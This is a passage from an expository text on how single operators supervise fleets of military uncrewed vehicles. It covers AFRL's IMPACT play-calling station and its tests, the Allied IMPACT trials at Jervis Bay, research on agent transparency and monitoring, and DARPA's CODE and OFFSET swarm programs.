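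*Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2013) reports an early usability evaluation of the delegation interface, in which operators directed three simulated aircraft. They could call a play aloud, or build one for one or more aircraft by dragging symbols into "activity windows" with a mouse or a finger. Speech let them skip menu steps. Operators found several input methods useful but wanted to switch between them partway through calling a play, for example by naming the play aloud and then clicking on the target. Pilots in a related demonstration with a single aircraft thought speech was a natural way to call plays, but they worried about how much vocabulary they would have to memorize if the number of plays grew.

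### Three services and one station

A Pentagon program, the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, funded a larger system. The program aimed to draw ideas from working scientists in the military's own laboratories and to get the services to collaborate (McNally, 2016, *Autonomy researchers discuss future recommendations*). In June 2013, the Pentagon selected seven of more than 50 proposals (Cronk, 2013, *Cost-saving Pilot Programs to Support Warfighter Autonomy*). Air & Space Forces Magazine put the expected cost at about $45 million over three years, an average of less than $6.5 million per project. The Army's helicopter associate cost many times more than that average.

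One of the seven projects, "Realizing Autonomy via Intelligent Adaptive Hybrid Control", ran from fiscal year 2014 through 2016. It produced IMPACT, the Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies ("UxV" means any kind of uncrewed vehicle). A team from the Air Force, Army and Navy built it. AFRL led the work on the operator's interface, the software agent that recommended vehicles, the test bed and the tests with operators. The Navy's laboratory worked on monitoring plays in progress, and the Army's laboratory studied how much an agent should explain about its advice.

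General Dynamics sells the Army a product with the same acronym, the Integrated Mission Planning and Airspace Control Tools, which is unrelated to AFRL's control station. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Army successfully demonstrates IMPACT Mission Planning System* (2024) describes a trial in which two Army corps used the tools to plan missions and manage airspace.

### One alarm, step by step

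The operator's job was to defend a simulated military base. The vehicles patrolled until something happened, and the operator then pulled one or more off patrol to investigate or respond. The table shows how the operator uses the station to handle a typical event, an unidentified boat approaching the base.

| Step | What happens | Component responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A message reports the boat, and a list of the prescribed responses appears under it | Chat window and task manager |
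| Play call | The operator calls for air surveillance at the boat's position | Map menu, play icons or speech recognizer |
| Choice of vehicle | The software recommends a drone | Intelligent agent |
| Route | The software finds the shortest way there that avoids no-fly zones | Cooperative control planner |
| Proposal | The drone and its planned route appear on the map as a dashed line | Fusion, the framework that connects the components |
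| Edits and approval | The operator changes details if necessary and clicks a check mark | Play-calling interface |
| Execution | The drone leaves its patrol and flies to the boat | Vehicle simulation |
| Monitoring | The operator receives an alert if the drone is going to arrive late | Autonomics framework |

The operator worked at four screens. The upper center screen always showed the vehicles' current positions. The screen below it was a "sandbox" for preparing orders, where the operator could try out a plan and adjust it without moving any vehicle (Rowe, Spriggs and Hooper, *Fusion*, 2015). The left screen held reference information, and the right one showed video from the vehicles.

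The operator could call the play in several ways. Right-clicking a place or vehicle on the map opened a ring of icons around it, showing only the plays that made sense there. For a boat, for instance, the ring left out plays for ground vehicles. The operator could also pick the play from a panel of icons and then choose a location, or open it from the task manager's list of responses. To use speech, the operator pressed a foot pedal and said something like "air surveillance at the flight line".

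The agent chose a vehicle by comparing factors such as travel time, fuel and weather. It used a framework for complex event processing, a technique that looks for meaningful patterns in streams of incoming data. Often more than one vehicle could do the job. The agent could then generate several courses of action, and a chart compared them on the factors that mattered to the mission. For example, one drone might reach the boat sooner, while another had the fuel to stay longer.

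The operator could accept the recommendation or add information that the software lacked. For example, the operator could report poor visibility from fog over the water, which might call for a different sensor and therefore a different drone. The operator could also name the sensor, give the play a priority, change the circling pattern to a figure eight, or tell the planner what to optimize for. In Miller's terms, the play is an order by plan, the choice of sensor is a stipulation, and the choice of what to optimize is a small piece of policy. The vehicles carried out a plan only after the operator approved it, so the station worked at level 5 on the ten-level scale. Operators could also build a play from scratch or steer a vehicle by hand.

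Calhoun, Ruff and Frost argue in *IMPACT: Interfaces for Operator-Autonomy Teaming* (2017) that keeping the decision with the operator helps avoid "automation surprises". A table listed the active plays and the vehicles assigned to each, and a separate matrix showed how each play was progressing. These displays matter more with twelve vehicles than with four. An operator who sends a drone to look at the boat may take it from a play that still needs it.

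Each component had its own message format. Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015), in *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, list how to handle these formats among the research questions behind Fusion. Fusion passed all messages through a central hub, where any component could pick up what it needed. Rowe and colleagues call this communication "transparent", meaning that the operator seemed to be using a single program. That is nearly the opposite of showing the operator what the automation is doing and why. If the station proposed a strange plan, the interface didn't show whether the agent had picked the wrong drone or the planner had drawn a bad route.

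Fusion also recorded every click and keystroke and saved the state of each component about 30 times a second, which let researchers measure response times. Rowe and colleagues wanted operators to be able to rewind the scenario in the sandbox and review anything they had missed, while the upper screen kept showing the present.

### Tests with six and twelve vehicles

AFRL tested an early version in the project's first year. Operators had 13 plays and six vehicles: three aircraft, two ground vehicles and one boat. The seven volunteers included three with experience flying uncrewed aircraft and four from the Air Force's security forces, who guard bases. One ran out of time, so the results come from the other six. After about an hour of training, they went through one 20-minute scenario, each calling about five plays. Rowe and colleagues report positive feedback from everyone. The test didn't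 compare the system with another control station, so it was mainly useful for showing the designers what to fix.

The later version had 25 plays, two kinds of patrol and twelve vehicles, four each in the air, on the ground and on the water. Some of the vehicles carried weapons. This time AFRL compared IMPACT with a baseline station that represented the state of the art and had neither plays nor speech control. The eight volunteers all had relevant military experience, and six had piloted uncrewed aircraft. They trained for a full day. The next day, each completed four one-hour missions, two with each station. The missions varied in the number of tasks and the time between them.

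The missions mixed emergencies with routine duties, such as photographing all four sides of a building at set intervals or sending a drone ahead of a ground vehicle. The commander also asked questions by chat, such as how long it would take to set up a show of force at one of the gates.

Operators did better on several measures of mission performance with IMPACT than with the baseline. They needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out a play and rated IMPACT more usable. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues conclude in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017) that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles.

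Every operator used both stations, so differences in skill between operators could not explain the better performance with IMPACT. But the test compared complete stations. IMPACT had plays, an agent that picked vehicles, a planner and a monitor, and the baseline lacked the plays that tied these together. The agent and planner may have produced most of the improvement, in which case an interface with a good task list and no plays might have done nearly as well. AFRL had also designed the station it was testing, and eight people are too few to show how much the benefit varies between operators.

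One operator managed where the twelve vehicles went and what they did, while a member of the research staff, acting as sensor operator, watched the video and reported what it showed. In service, interpreting video from twelve vehicles could easily occupy more than one person. The test therefore supports the claim that one person can direct a dozen vehicles in such a mission, but not that one person can do all the work involved.

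### Speech, touch and mouse

AFRL had designed every step of play-calling to work with mouse, touch and speech, following operators' comments on FLEX-IT and earlier research in which most users preferred having several input methods. In the tests, however, operators used the mouse almost exclusively. In the six-vehicle test, two people used speech to call plays, and one used touch but completed no plays correctly with it. Correctly completed plays took nearly the same time by speech as by mouse, with a mean difference of 2.5 seconds.

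The designers then tried to fix the two weaker methods, touch and speech. For touch, they enlarged the play icons from about 6.4 to 7.9 millimeters across and installed a larger screen at a lower angle. The icons were still about half the size the relevant military standard recommends, and the larger screen required longer reaches. For speech, they expanded the vocabulary from 84 words to 322, which allowed tens of millions of phrases instead of 2,160.

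In the twelve-vehicle test, the operators called 385 of the 388 plays with the mouse, three by speech and none by touch.

Unreliable recognition probably explains much of the trouble with speech. In the six-vehicle test, the recognizer's word error rate was 22 percent for phrases it had been built to accept. With the bigger vocabulary it was 23 percent, or 34 percent when phrases outside the grammar were included. If errors were independent, a 23 percent rate would mean that a six-word command like "air surveillance at the flight line" was recognized correctly only about one time in five. Errors tend to cluster, so the real success rate was probably higher, but operators in the first test sometimes had to repeat a command several times, while a mouse click on an icon worked every time.

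Procedural errors could cause much longer delays than misheard words. The approval step that keeps a person in charge can also leave an order waiting unnoticed. In the twelve-vehicle test, two operators called a play by speech but left its window open, unconfirmed, while they called other plays. The spoken calls took an average of more than 14 minutes to complete.

Operators still mostly used speech to answer the commander's questions, for example by asking the system which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest. Finding an answer with the mouse could take several steps, whereas calling a play took a couple of clicks on a map they were already looking at. Speech helps most when a person's hands or eyes are busy, and these operators sat at a desk with a hand on the mouse. Security forces members liked the spoken commands because they resembled the dispatch calls they made at work. A recognizer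 that makes far fewer mistakes, or a language model that accepts ordinary phrasing, would remove the operators' main complaint, but the mouse would still be better for pointing at a place.

Operators also differed in how they called plays. Seven of the eight used the ring menu on the map, the most common method overall. Two called most of their plays from the task manager, and three mainly used the panel of icons. AFRL's researchers suggested combining a sketch on the map with a spoken phrase, so an operator could draw a spot and say "loiter here for 10 minutes".

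### Allied IMPACT at Jervis Bay

The Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defense research, adopted the American station as the basis for the next version, Allied IMPACT (AIM). iTnews' *Defence is building a system to control autonomous fleets* (2017) reported that experts from the Australian, British and American air forces had already tried an earlier version and that a more advanced demonstration was due in 2018. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory wanted this kind of control so that fleets could grow without needing ever more people.

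The demonstration took place at Jervis Bay on Australia's east coast, during the exercise Autonomous Warrior. According to SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019), the exercise ran from 5 to 23 November 2018 and combined an industry exhibition, the navy's and army's own exercises, and the allied scientific trials, nicknamed "The Wizard of Aus". Naval Today's *Australian Navy kicks off exercise Autonomous Warrior* reported 38 uncrewed vehicles in the whole exercise. A single operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 vehicles, of which eleven were simulated and six were real, including vehicles in the air, at sea and on the ground.

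*Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) describes how the allies had extended the system, which now joined 22 components from 14 organisations. One Australian component had an on-screen human figure that briefed the operator, answered questions and explained recommendations. Another used intelligence reports and simulations of how a threat might behave to suggest where a search was most likely to find it. A third recorded the mission and helped the team review it soon afterward.

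The four evaluations differed in who was at the controls and what the operator was controlling:

| Evaluation | At the controls | Vehicles | Comparison with another station |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRL, six-vehicle version | Six volunteers | All simulated | None |
| AFRL, twelve-vehicle version | Eight volunteers | All simulated | Baseline without plays |
| Jervis Bay, six live trials | An experienced AIM operator, while seven military experts watched | Real and simulated | None |
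| Jervis Bay, seven simulated trials | The military experts | All simulated | None |

The live trials covered smuggling, the protection of a military unit and an attack on a base. Australian Defence Magazine's *Autonomous Warrior gets underway at Jervis Bay* describes the exercise's smuggling scenario, in which underwater vehicles had to find weapons that smugglers had dumped and identify them down to their serial numbers. Each simulated trial lasted an hour and combined elements of all three scenarios in 35 tasks.

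In the simulated trials, Pongracic and colleagues found that the experts completed more than 92 percent of the mission on average. The experts took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and 69 seconds to answer a question from the commander, though these times varied a good deal, particularly for the questions. More than 95 percent of their answers were accurate. They rated their situation awareness as high. Their workload came mainly from time pressure and mental effort. Pongracic and colleagues considered it acceptable, though the experts let some less valuable tasks go, which presumably explains part of why they did not complete the whole mission.

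Six of the seven experts thought the concept had great value for future operations, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed. All seven expected it to shorten responses to new events, and one wrote that the software "is able to create plays quicker than a human". But the trials at Jervis Bay had no baseline station, so they can't show whether 100 seconds was fast. The experts were judging that responses would be quicker, and in the live trials they did so while watching someone who already knew the system well.

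The experts' trust in the system varied, which Pongracic and colleagues attribute to immature software, the experts' limited understanding of it, or both. One expert praised its adaptability but wanted more time with it to build proficiency and trust. A week of demonstrations also provides little evidence of how trust would change after the software made a serious mistake.

Pongracic and colleagues summarize the goal as a move from four people running one vehicle to one person running more than ten, which would cut labor per vehicle at least fortyfold. The trials went only part of the way, with six live vehicles. The ratio also includes only the person at the console, not those who launch, recover and repair the vehicles. More than 100 scientists from eight laboratories worked on the demonstration and its evaluation.

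Allied IMPACT remained a research system. According to Pongracic and colleagues, its results included an architecture for connecting the allies' uncrewed systems, which they hoped would guide industry, and savings for each country from sharing development. AFRL's designers kept working on how operators and software could share tasks, and *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management* (Frost, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019) presented another interface.

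## What a called play hides from the operator

An IMPACT operator could send a drone to look at a boat in a couple of clicks, and the map showed the proposed route as a dashed line before anything moved. For one drone and one boat, that route is most of what the operator needs to know. A play for several vehicles involves far more decisions. Suppose an operator guarding a base with twelve vehicles hears of an intruder in the scrub to the north and calls "area search, north sector, four vehicles". The call leaves at least five decisions to the software.

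| What the call leaves open | What the software might decide | How that could surprise the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicles go | The four that can arrive soonest | They include the only armed drone |
| Which tasks those vehicles abandon | One drone leaves its patrol of the south fence | Nobody is watching the south fence |
| Routes and search pattern | Parallel tracks, starting from the west | The intruder hears the aircraft and slips out to the east |
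| What changes the plan | Two vehicles circle any possible sighting | Half the sector goes unsearched while they circle a deer |
| What happens when the radio link drops | The vehicle flies back to a set point | A strip of the sector has no coverage |

The operator can check the first three before approving the plan, but is more likely to overlook an abandoned patrol than a line on a map. The last two are conditional, so a map of the planned routes does not show them. The operator learns of them when a vehicle turns off its track, and must then work out whether it is following the play, obeying a standing rule or malfunctioning.

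In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller calls the background rules behind an order, such as the return to a set point, its "backplane". An operator has to presume these rules, because writing an order that covered every contingency would amount to programming. If the operator presumes wrongly, sensible behavior looks like a fault. In Miller's example, a quarterback who can't throw a Hail Mary may run with the ball instead, which everyone on the team would recognize as useful. A drone whose camera fails during the search improvises in the same way if it climbs to relay radio signals for the other three. An operator who doesn't know that relaying is one of the drone's default behaviors sees only that it has stopped searching.

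### Reporting against the order

Showing the operator everything a play hides would use up the time the play saved. Suppose that directing the four vehicles by waypoints takes 80 seconds and calling the play takes 10. If the operator then spends four seconds checking each of the five matters for each vehicle, the checking takes another 80 seconds, for a total of 90. For that reason, in *Delegation and transparency*, Miller rejects full transparency as a goal and proposes that the act of delegating should shape what the machine reports.

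An order creates expectations about actions and outcomes, so the machine can concentrate on confirming them and, more importantly, on reporting when they fail. Miller's example is an anesthesiologist supervising several subordinates, who reviews their plans at the start, hears periodic updates, and may be interrupted only for a significant departure from the plan. In the search, the operator would similarly review the routes before launch, occasionally see what share of the sector has been covered, and receive an alert if a vehicle drops out.

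Miller thinks an explicit order helps an operator judge how far to trust a play. He uses John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in an uncertain situation. The order makes those goals clear and gives the operator something to compare the result with. If the search goes badly, the operator can ask whether the software received the order, whether it took "north sector" to mean the same ground, and whether the vehicles were capable of the job. Each answer suggests a different correction. Miller adds that machines, "to date at least", do not pretend to comply while pursuing other goals, which removes one of the main reasons people distrust each other.

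The weakness is that a drone can neglect something important without departing from its order. A drone that leaves the south fence to join the search violates nothing in the search order, which didn't mention the fence. A report confined to the play would show four vehicles on time and on track. The warning has to come from a background rule in the backplane, such as one that no fence goes unwatched without the operator's consent. In Miller's account, a drone should likewise confirm that the commander wants it to fly a mission that would probably destroy it. But he conceded that the explicit order and the background rules will interact in surprising ways in any moderately complex system. His proposal gives the operator less to read, though it depends on designers having foreseen which omissions would matter.

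### The Army's three levels

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a three-level model based on what an operator needs to understand about a software agent. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory developed it with money from the Pentagon program that also funded IMPACT. At level 1, the interface shows the agent's current state, goal and proposed actions. At level 2, it shows the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. At level 3, it shows what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

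For the search, level 1 shows the four vehicles and their routes. Level 2 shows that the agent passed over the closest drone because its camera can't see through scrub. Level 3 gives a finishing time of 40 minutes and a warning that this figure relies on an old weather report. The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness, but they don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome.

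They accepted that more information should mean more work, but hoped that good displays would offset much of it. For IMPACT they suggested making a vehicle's icon larger the better it suited the plan, so that the operator could quickly see why the agent had not chosen the nearest vehicle. Fuel would appear as a stack of blocks, with each plan's consumption in its own color and a red line at the refueling limit. Several of these ideas came from Kilgore and Voshell. Their display for a lost link would mark where contact ended, where the vehicle had been heading, where its programming is now taking it and where it will go once contact returns. The map would then show the information in the last row of the table above.

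Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to produce calibrated trust, meaning that the operator accepts good plans and rejects bad ones. They did not expect it to increase trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. A display therefore works if operators accept more of the good plans and reject more of the bad ones. A rise in trust ratings alone is little evidence of that.

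### What operators did with the extra information

Mercado and colleagues (2016) ran that test in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* with college students who directed a mixed team of simulated vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as an alternative. Each student completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only the basic plan. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as speed, sensor coverage and the suitability of each vehicle, in a text box and a segmented wheel. The highest level also showed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect speed.

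In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because the agent lacked information the students had received, such as a message about the commander's intent. The students could catch the error if they understood what the agent had and hadn't considered.

DST Group, Australia's defence research organization, reports the results in a review of early transparency experiments. Students correctly accepted good plans about 76 percent of the time with the basic display, 87 percent when it added reasons, and 89 percent when it added both reasons and uncertainty. They correctly rejected bad plans about 55, 67 and 81 percent of the time. Reasons accounted for nearly all the improvement on good plans, while uncertainty accounted for about half the improvement on bad ones. Neither response time nor workload rose.

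How far these figures apply to a working station depends on the agent's error rate, which was high. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right in 62.5 percent of missions. By the rates above, students with the basic display were right in about 68 percent and those with the fullest display in 86 percent. If the agent had been right more than about 88 percent of the time, accepting everything would have beaten even the students with the fullest display, because they rejected 11 percent of its good plans. Their rates would presumably have shifted with a better agent, and one bad plan may do more harm than several needless rejections. Still, explanations are most useful when the software errs often or its errors are serious.

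Other experiments varied the agent's disclosures in similar ways. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a changed layout and without the basic-plan condition. Wright and colleagues used RoboLeader, an agent that advised participants on rerouting a convoy, and varied whether it gave a reason for a route change and how old the information was. Selkowitz and colleagues had participants monitor a single robotic mule that carried a squad's supplies. Helldin and colleagues tested displays of sensor accuracy and uncertainty with people who classified targets. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) and the DST Group review report these results:

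| Experiment | Best performance | Response time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado | Reasons and uncertainty | No change | No change | Highest with the fullest display |
| Stowers | Reasons, forecasts and uncertainty | Longer with more information | No increase | Higher with more information |
| Wright, first convoy experiment | Reasons only | No change | No increase from reasons | Lowest with reasons only |
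| Selkowitz | Reasons and forecasts, for situation awareness | Not measured | No change | Highest with reasons and forecasts |
| Helldin | Sensor accuracy and uncertainty | Longer | Higher | Higher |

The experiments' most consistent finding is that participants usually performed better when they could see why the agent recommended something. The results conflict on what happens after that.

In Wright's first convoy experiment, participants who received a reason for a route change, such as dense fog, accepted fewer bad changes. When the message also said that the fog report was an hour old, participants performed about as well as those who had received no reason. An hour-old report could justify either doubt or going ahead anyway, and the message did not help participants decide which. Participants who performed worse also reported more trust, the reverse of Mercado's pattern, so a designer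 relying on trust ratings would have picked the wrong display. In a second experiment, participants knew about both the old and the new route. The agent's reasons then helped little, and did the most harm to people whose questionnaire answers suggested that they were prone to complacency.

Researchers also disagree about uncertainty displays. The displays helped Mercado's students reject bad plans, but Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues warn in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017) that they may lower trust and make an interface seem less usable. Chen, Barnes and colleagues found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that adding uncertainty information did not raise trust further, and that greater transparency need not increase workload. Lower trust is no objection if the agent deserves less of it, but a display that nobody can act on is a problem.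 The squad's mule showed its uncertainty with faint outlines around icons, and participants understood it no better.

Response time probably depends on how much there is to read and how it is laid out. Stowers and colleagues moved the explanations off the map into a separate panel of text and sliding bars, and their participants took longer. DST Group also describes an earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues, in which participants guided soldiers and a robot between checkpoints and spent longer at each one when they had more information. Participants who received forecasts of resource use as well as reasons used more fuel than those who received only reasons.

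These results don't refute Miller's argument, which concerns an operator who has several plays running and called them in order to think about something else. The students read about one mission at a time, and their main task was judging the plan, which included reading its explanation. The explanations in Mercado's experiment were also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. An agent in the field may misjudge its own sensor or give a reason based on stale data, and a clear explanation that relies on such an error could make a bad plan more persuasive. The boat interfaces that van Tuijn and colleagues designed in 2026 address this by letting the operator check each suggestion against unfiltered data, though nobody has measured whether operators do.

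An explanation is also more useful when the operator can respond to it. If the agent reports that it planned around three constraints, an operator with fresh intelligence can tell it to ignore the third. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* revises the Army's model to make communication two-way, so that the agent also receives the person's goals and reasons, and both know who is responsible for each task. The IMPACT station already let operators change the constraints behind a plan, but as of 2018 no experiment had specifically tested the two-way model.

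### Watching the plan for the operator

Once the operator approves a play, the task changes from judging the plan to noticing when it goes wrong. In IMPACT, the autonomics framework does this monitoring and generates the late-arrival alerts that *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* also describes. In the search, the plan might put the last drone in the sector at 14:10. If a headwind pushes its estimated arrival to 14:16, the operator is alerted in time to send another vehicle or accept the delay. This is close to what Miller asked for, since the approved play sets the expectations and the operator is told about the exceptions.

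The designers of such a monitor must decide how large an exception should be before it interrupts the operator. Alerts for every ten-second delay would overwhelm the operator, while a ten-minute threshold would hide the effect of the headwind. One approach is to estimate the value of each alert from how likely the operator is to act on it and how much acting would help. A six-minute delay could justify an alert if the intruder is moving, but not if the play is a routine photograph of a building.

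A monitor of this kind can check only conditions that the plan represents. It would find nothing wrong if all four drones entered the sector on schedule and flew their tracks exactly while the intruder walked out of the other side, or while fog hid the ground from their cameras. It also cannot detect that the commander has lost interest in the search, or that the report of an intruder was false, unless someone enters that information. A vehicle on a strange course may have a fault or may have found a better route, and software that compares it only with the original plan will treat the two alike. After a lost link, the monitor has no new data and can only project the vehicle's position from its programming.

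These gaps matter more because of how people respond to alerts. Chen and colleagues draw on work that separates compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when none does. A good monitor encourages reliance. After twenty searches without an alert, the operator stops checking the north sector, but there will also be no alert if the monitor cannot detect the problem. Whitlow and colleagues' untested idea of listing what the software left out of each decision could help here. With a note beside the play that the monitor does not check visibility, the operator would know which camera to look at.

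## Field trials and software in service since 2008

Outdoors, drones lose contact behind buildings and fly toward unmapped trees. These problems don't arise in a simulator, where every vehicle reports its position and the map shows every obstacle. An operator who has delegated the details depends on the vehicles to cope with such problems.

Between 2008 and 2011, members of the NATO research group HFM-170 held fifteen national demonstrations of people supervising several uncrewed vehicles. Such a series can show that an idea works on different kinds of vehicle and reveal difficulties that several laboratories share. It is poor evidence about which interface works best, because each country had its own vehicles, missions and crews. Workload scores from different laboratories are hard to compare in any case. Demonstrators also tend to choose scenarios they expect to work, which hides how often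 a system would fail.

NATO researchers met again in Prague in May 2012, saw 13 demonstrations, and split into three groups to discuss research priorities. Britain's naval program MAPLE (Maritime Autonomous Platform Exploitation) started from the premise that uncrewed vehicles could give one ship the impact of several, but only if they did not add to operators' workload. The program's fourth phase ended with demonstrations in May 2019.

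### CODE and the lost radio link

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program developed software to let existing uncrewed aircraft continue a mission as a group when an enemy jams GPS and their link to the operator. According to Hoffman (2018), the aircraft were to find, track, identify and engage moving targets on land and at sea under established rules of engagement, with one mission commander supervising. In Miller's terms, this is delegation by goal, with the rules of engagement as constraints. The early playbook prototypes did not support delegation by goal.

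Before CODE, an aircraft that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, and each aircraft needed at least one operator, according to DARPA (2019). CODE aircraft instead share what they find and adjust to one another's problems. If one of six aircraft searching a coastline loses its camera, the other five can divide its stretch among themselves without asking an operator. Under the older arrangement, they would fly their own programs and leave a gap.

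At China Lake, California, teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon fitted RQ-23 Tigershark drones with software that controlled their heading, altitude, speed and sensors. DARPA (2018) called the progress promising. A harder three-week test followed at Yuma, Arizona, with up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. DARPA (2018) reported that the aircraft received objectives from a human commander, then worked together through long periods without communications or GPS. Some targets were planned and others appeared without warning, all behind a simulated air defense system (DARPA, 2018; Design World). Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration* reports that the commander supervised the aircraft at first, and that they kept to the intent of the mission plan after the link failed.

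All these accounts originate with DARPA, which paid for the work. They support the claim that a small group of aircraft can keep pursuing an objective without a radio link, but give little idea of how often the aircraft made choices the commander would have rejected. The commander also could not withdraw an objective while the link was down. If the commander learned ten minutes after the link failed that a convoy was carrying refugees, the aircraft would still be looking for it. Where the rules require a person to approve each attack, the approval must come before the link fails or after it returns.

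Ball reported in *DARPA Successfully Tests UAV Swarming Technologies* (March 2019) that the software would soon be ready to hand over to the Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and buys the Navy's aircraft.

### OFFSET's mock battles

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics program, or OFFSET, used many more vehicles, each much cheaper. It required its contractors to support at least 250 air and ground vehicles in a city. An earlier project under the same program manager, Timothy Chung, had needed two people to control fifty aircraft.

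Two contractor teams each built a complete system. Raytheon BBN led the team that built CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics). The team included Oregon State University and SIFT, the company that had worked with Honeywell on the playbook. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes CCAST's vehicles, small commercial models costing from about $750 to $3,900 each. Northrop Grumman built the second system, RISE (Rapid Integration Swarming Ecosystem). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) presents that system.

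The teams tested their systems on Army ranges built to look like towns. The last exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on a site about 300 meters across with some 45 buildings. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponized contagion there, and the swarm had to find and secure the important targets. The organizers put up 1,901 printed tags for enemies, civilians, bombs, medics and pieces of intelligence. A vehicle's camera read the tag, and software looked up what it meant. Some tags had a Bluetooth transmitter, so a vehicle and a bomb could "disable" each other by radio. Disabled vehicles had to drop their tasks until a medic revived them.

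This was a good test of directing many vehicles through a crowded place, but it did not test recognition of real people or weapons. Reading a printed code correctly is much easier than telling whether a man in a doorway is carrying a weapon or some other long object.

### Calling and combining tactics

In OFFSET, a play is called a tactic. In engineers.scot (2024), Adams compares the swarm commander to a quarterback, who calls a play and then changes a few details.

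CCAST's most common tactic was Surveil, which gathers information from the outside of a building. It needs drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. A central program, the dispatcher, picks suitable vehicles close to the building, and each then plans its own route. When a drone's battery runs low, another can take its place.

The CCAST commander wore a virtual reality headset and used a three-dimensional model of the town, because a flat map can't show the side of a building or which floor a vehicle is on. The commander could name the vehicles for a tactic, assign it to every vehicle with a certain label, or let the dispatcher choose. Adams and colleagues note that naming the vehicles gives the most control but takes time. To save time, the commander could point at a building and order Surveil with no further details. The system reported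 failures aloud, with phrases such as "Surveil failed".

In RISE, an operator drew a circle on the map to get an icon for an overhead scan, or an arrow to get one for following a route. Clicking the icon opened a short list of settings, which for an overhead scan were the altitude, the spacing between waypoints and the number of drones. Each had a default, such as five drones, so the operator could ignore the list. The software also guessed the target from the icon's position, applying a building scan to the nearest building and an overhead scan to the nearest marked area. This saves a step, but if the operator places the icon in an alley, a difference of a few meters can change which building the drones scan.

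Vehicles then bid for the work based on their distance from it, battery and condition, and a central program assigned the jobs. In the MIT planner, the vehicles had settled the auction among themselves. Taranta and colleagues preferred a central decision because it made clear which vehicles would go, and because negotiation among hundreds of vehicles would have congested the radio network.

| | CCAST | RISE |
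|---|---|---|
| How the operator gives an order | Hand controllers and menus in virtual reality | Gestures, drawn with a mouse on a laptop at Fort Campbell |
| Who picks the vehicles | The commander or the dispatcher | Central software, from the vehicles' bids; the operator can limit the choice to a selected group |
| How tactics combine | A prepared plan, released in phases | Icons linked on the map into chains |
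| Radio network | Vehicles connect through a base station | Vehicles relay messages for one another |
| Who directed the swarm at Fort Campbell | One swarm commander | A commander, an operator and a health engineer |

CCAST's team wrote the mission plan in advance and tested it in a simulator. Some tactics started with the mission, others when earlier ones finished, and others only when the commander sent a signal, which the display showed as a red button under a raised cover. The first phase usually collected information, the second located the main target, and the third secured it. The commander decided when conditions were right for the next phase, and could also order individual tactics using vehicles that the plan left free. The commander therefore gave approval at a few important points in the mission rather than before every play as in IMPACT.

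In RISE, the operator linked icons to make one tactic wait for another. By default, a tactic began only when every tactic before it had succeeded, and failed if any of them failed. If three scans led to an assault on a building and one scan failed, the assault never started, even if the other two had found everything it needed. The operator could avoid this by inserting an "or" symbol, which let the assault start after any one scan succeeded. A "not" symbol started a tactic when an earlier one failed, so the operator could prepare a fallback before the mission. The operator had to foresee which failures would matter when linking the tactics.

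Taranta and colleagues describe one opening plan from Fort Campbell. A timer immediately sent three fixed-wing aircraft to scan a wide area. A minute later, a second timer sent quadcopters to scan three smaller areas. After another minute, a third timer moved the ground vehicles along two routes into position. The plan used every available vehicle and contained nine tactics, counting the timers, and 14 sketched areas, routes and points.

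RISE also let people with no background in robotics write new tactics in Python, whereas operators of the first playbook prototype could not add top-level plays. The interface would ask the user to draw a sample of the gesture that should call the new tactic.

### The arithmetic of 174 vehicles

At Fort Campbell, one RISE operator controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier work that put the limit for one person at eight to twelve robots. They explain such limits with a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many similar robots one person can run:

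fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator spends on it each time. If each robot can go 55 seconds without attention and then needs five seconds of it, one person can run 12. To run 174 at five seconds each, every robot would have to go more than 14 minutes without attention.

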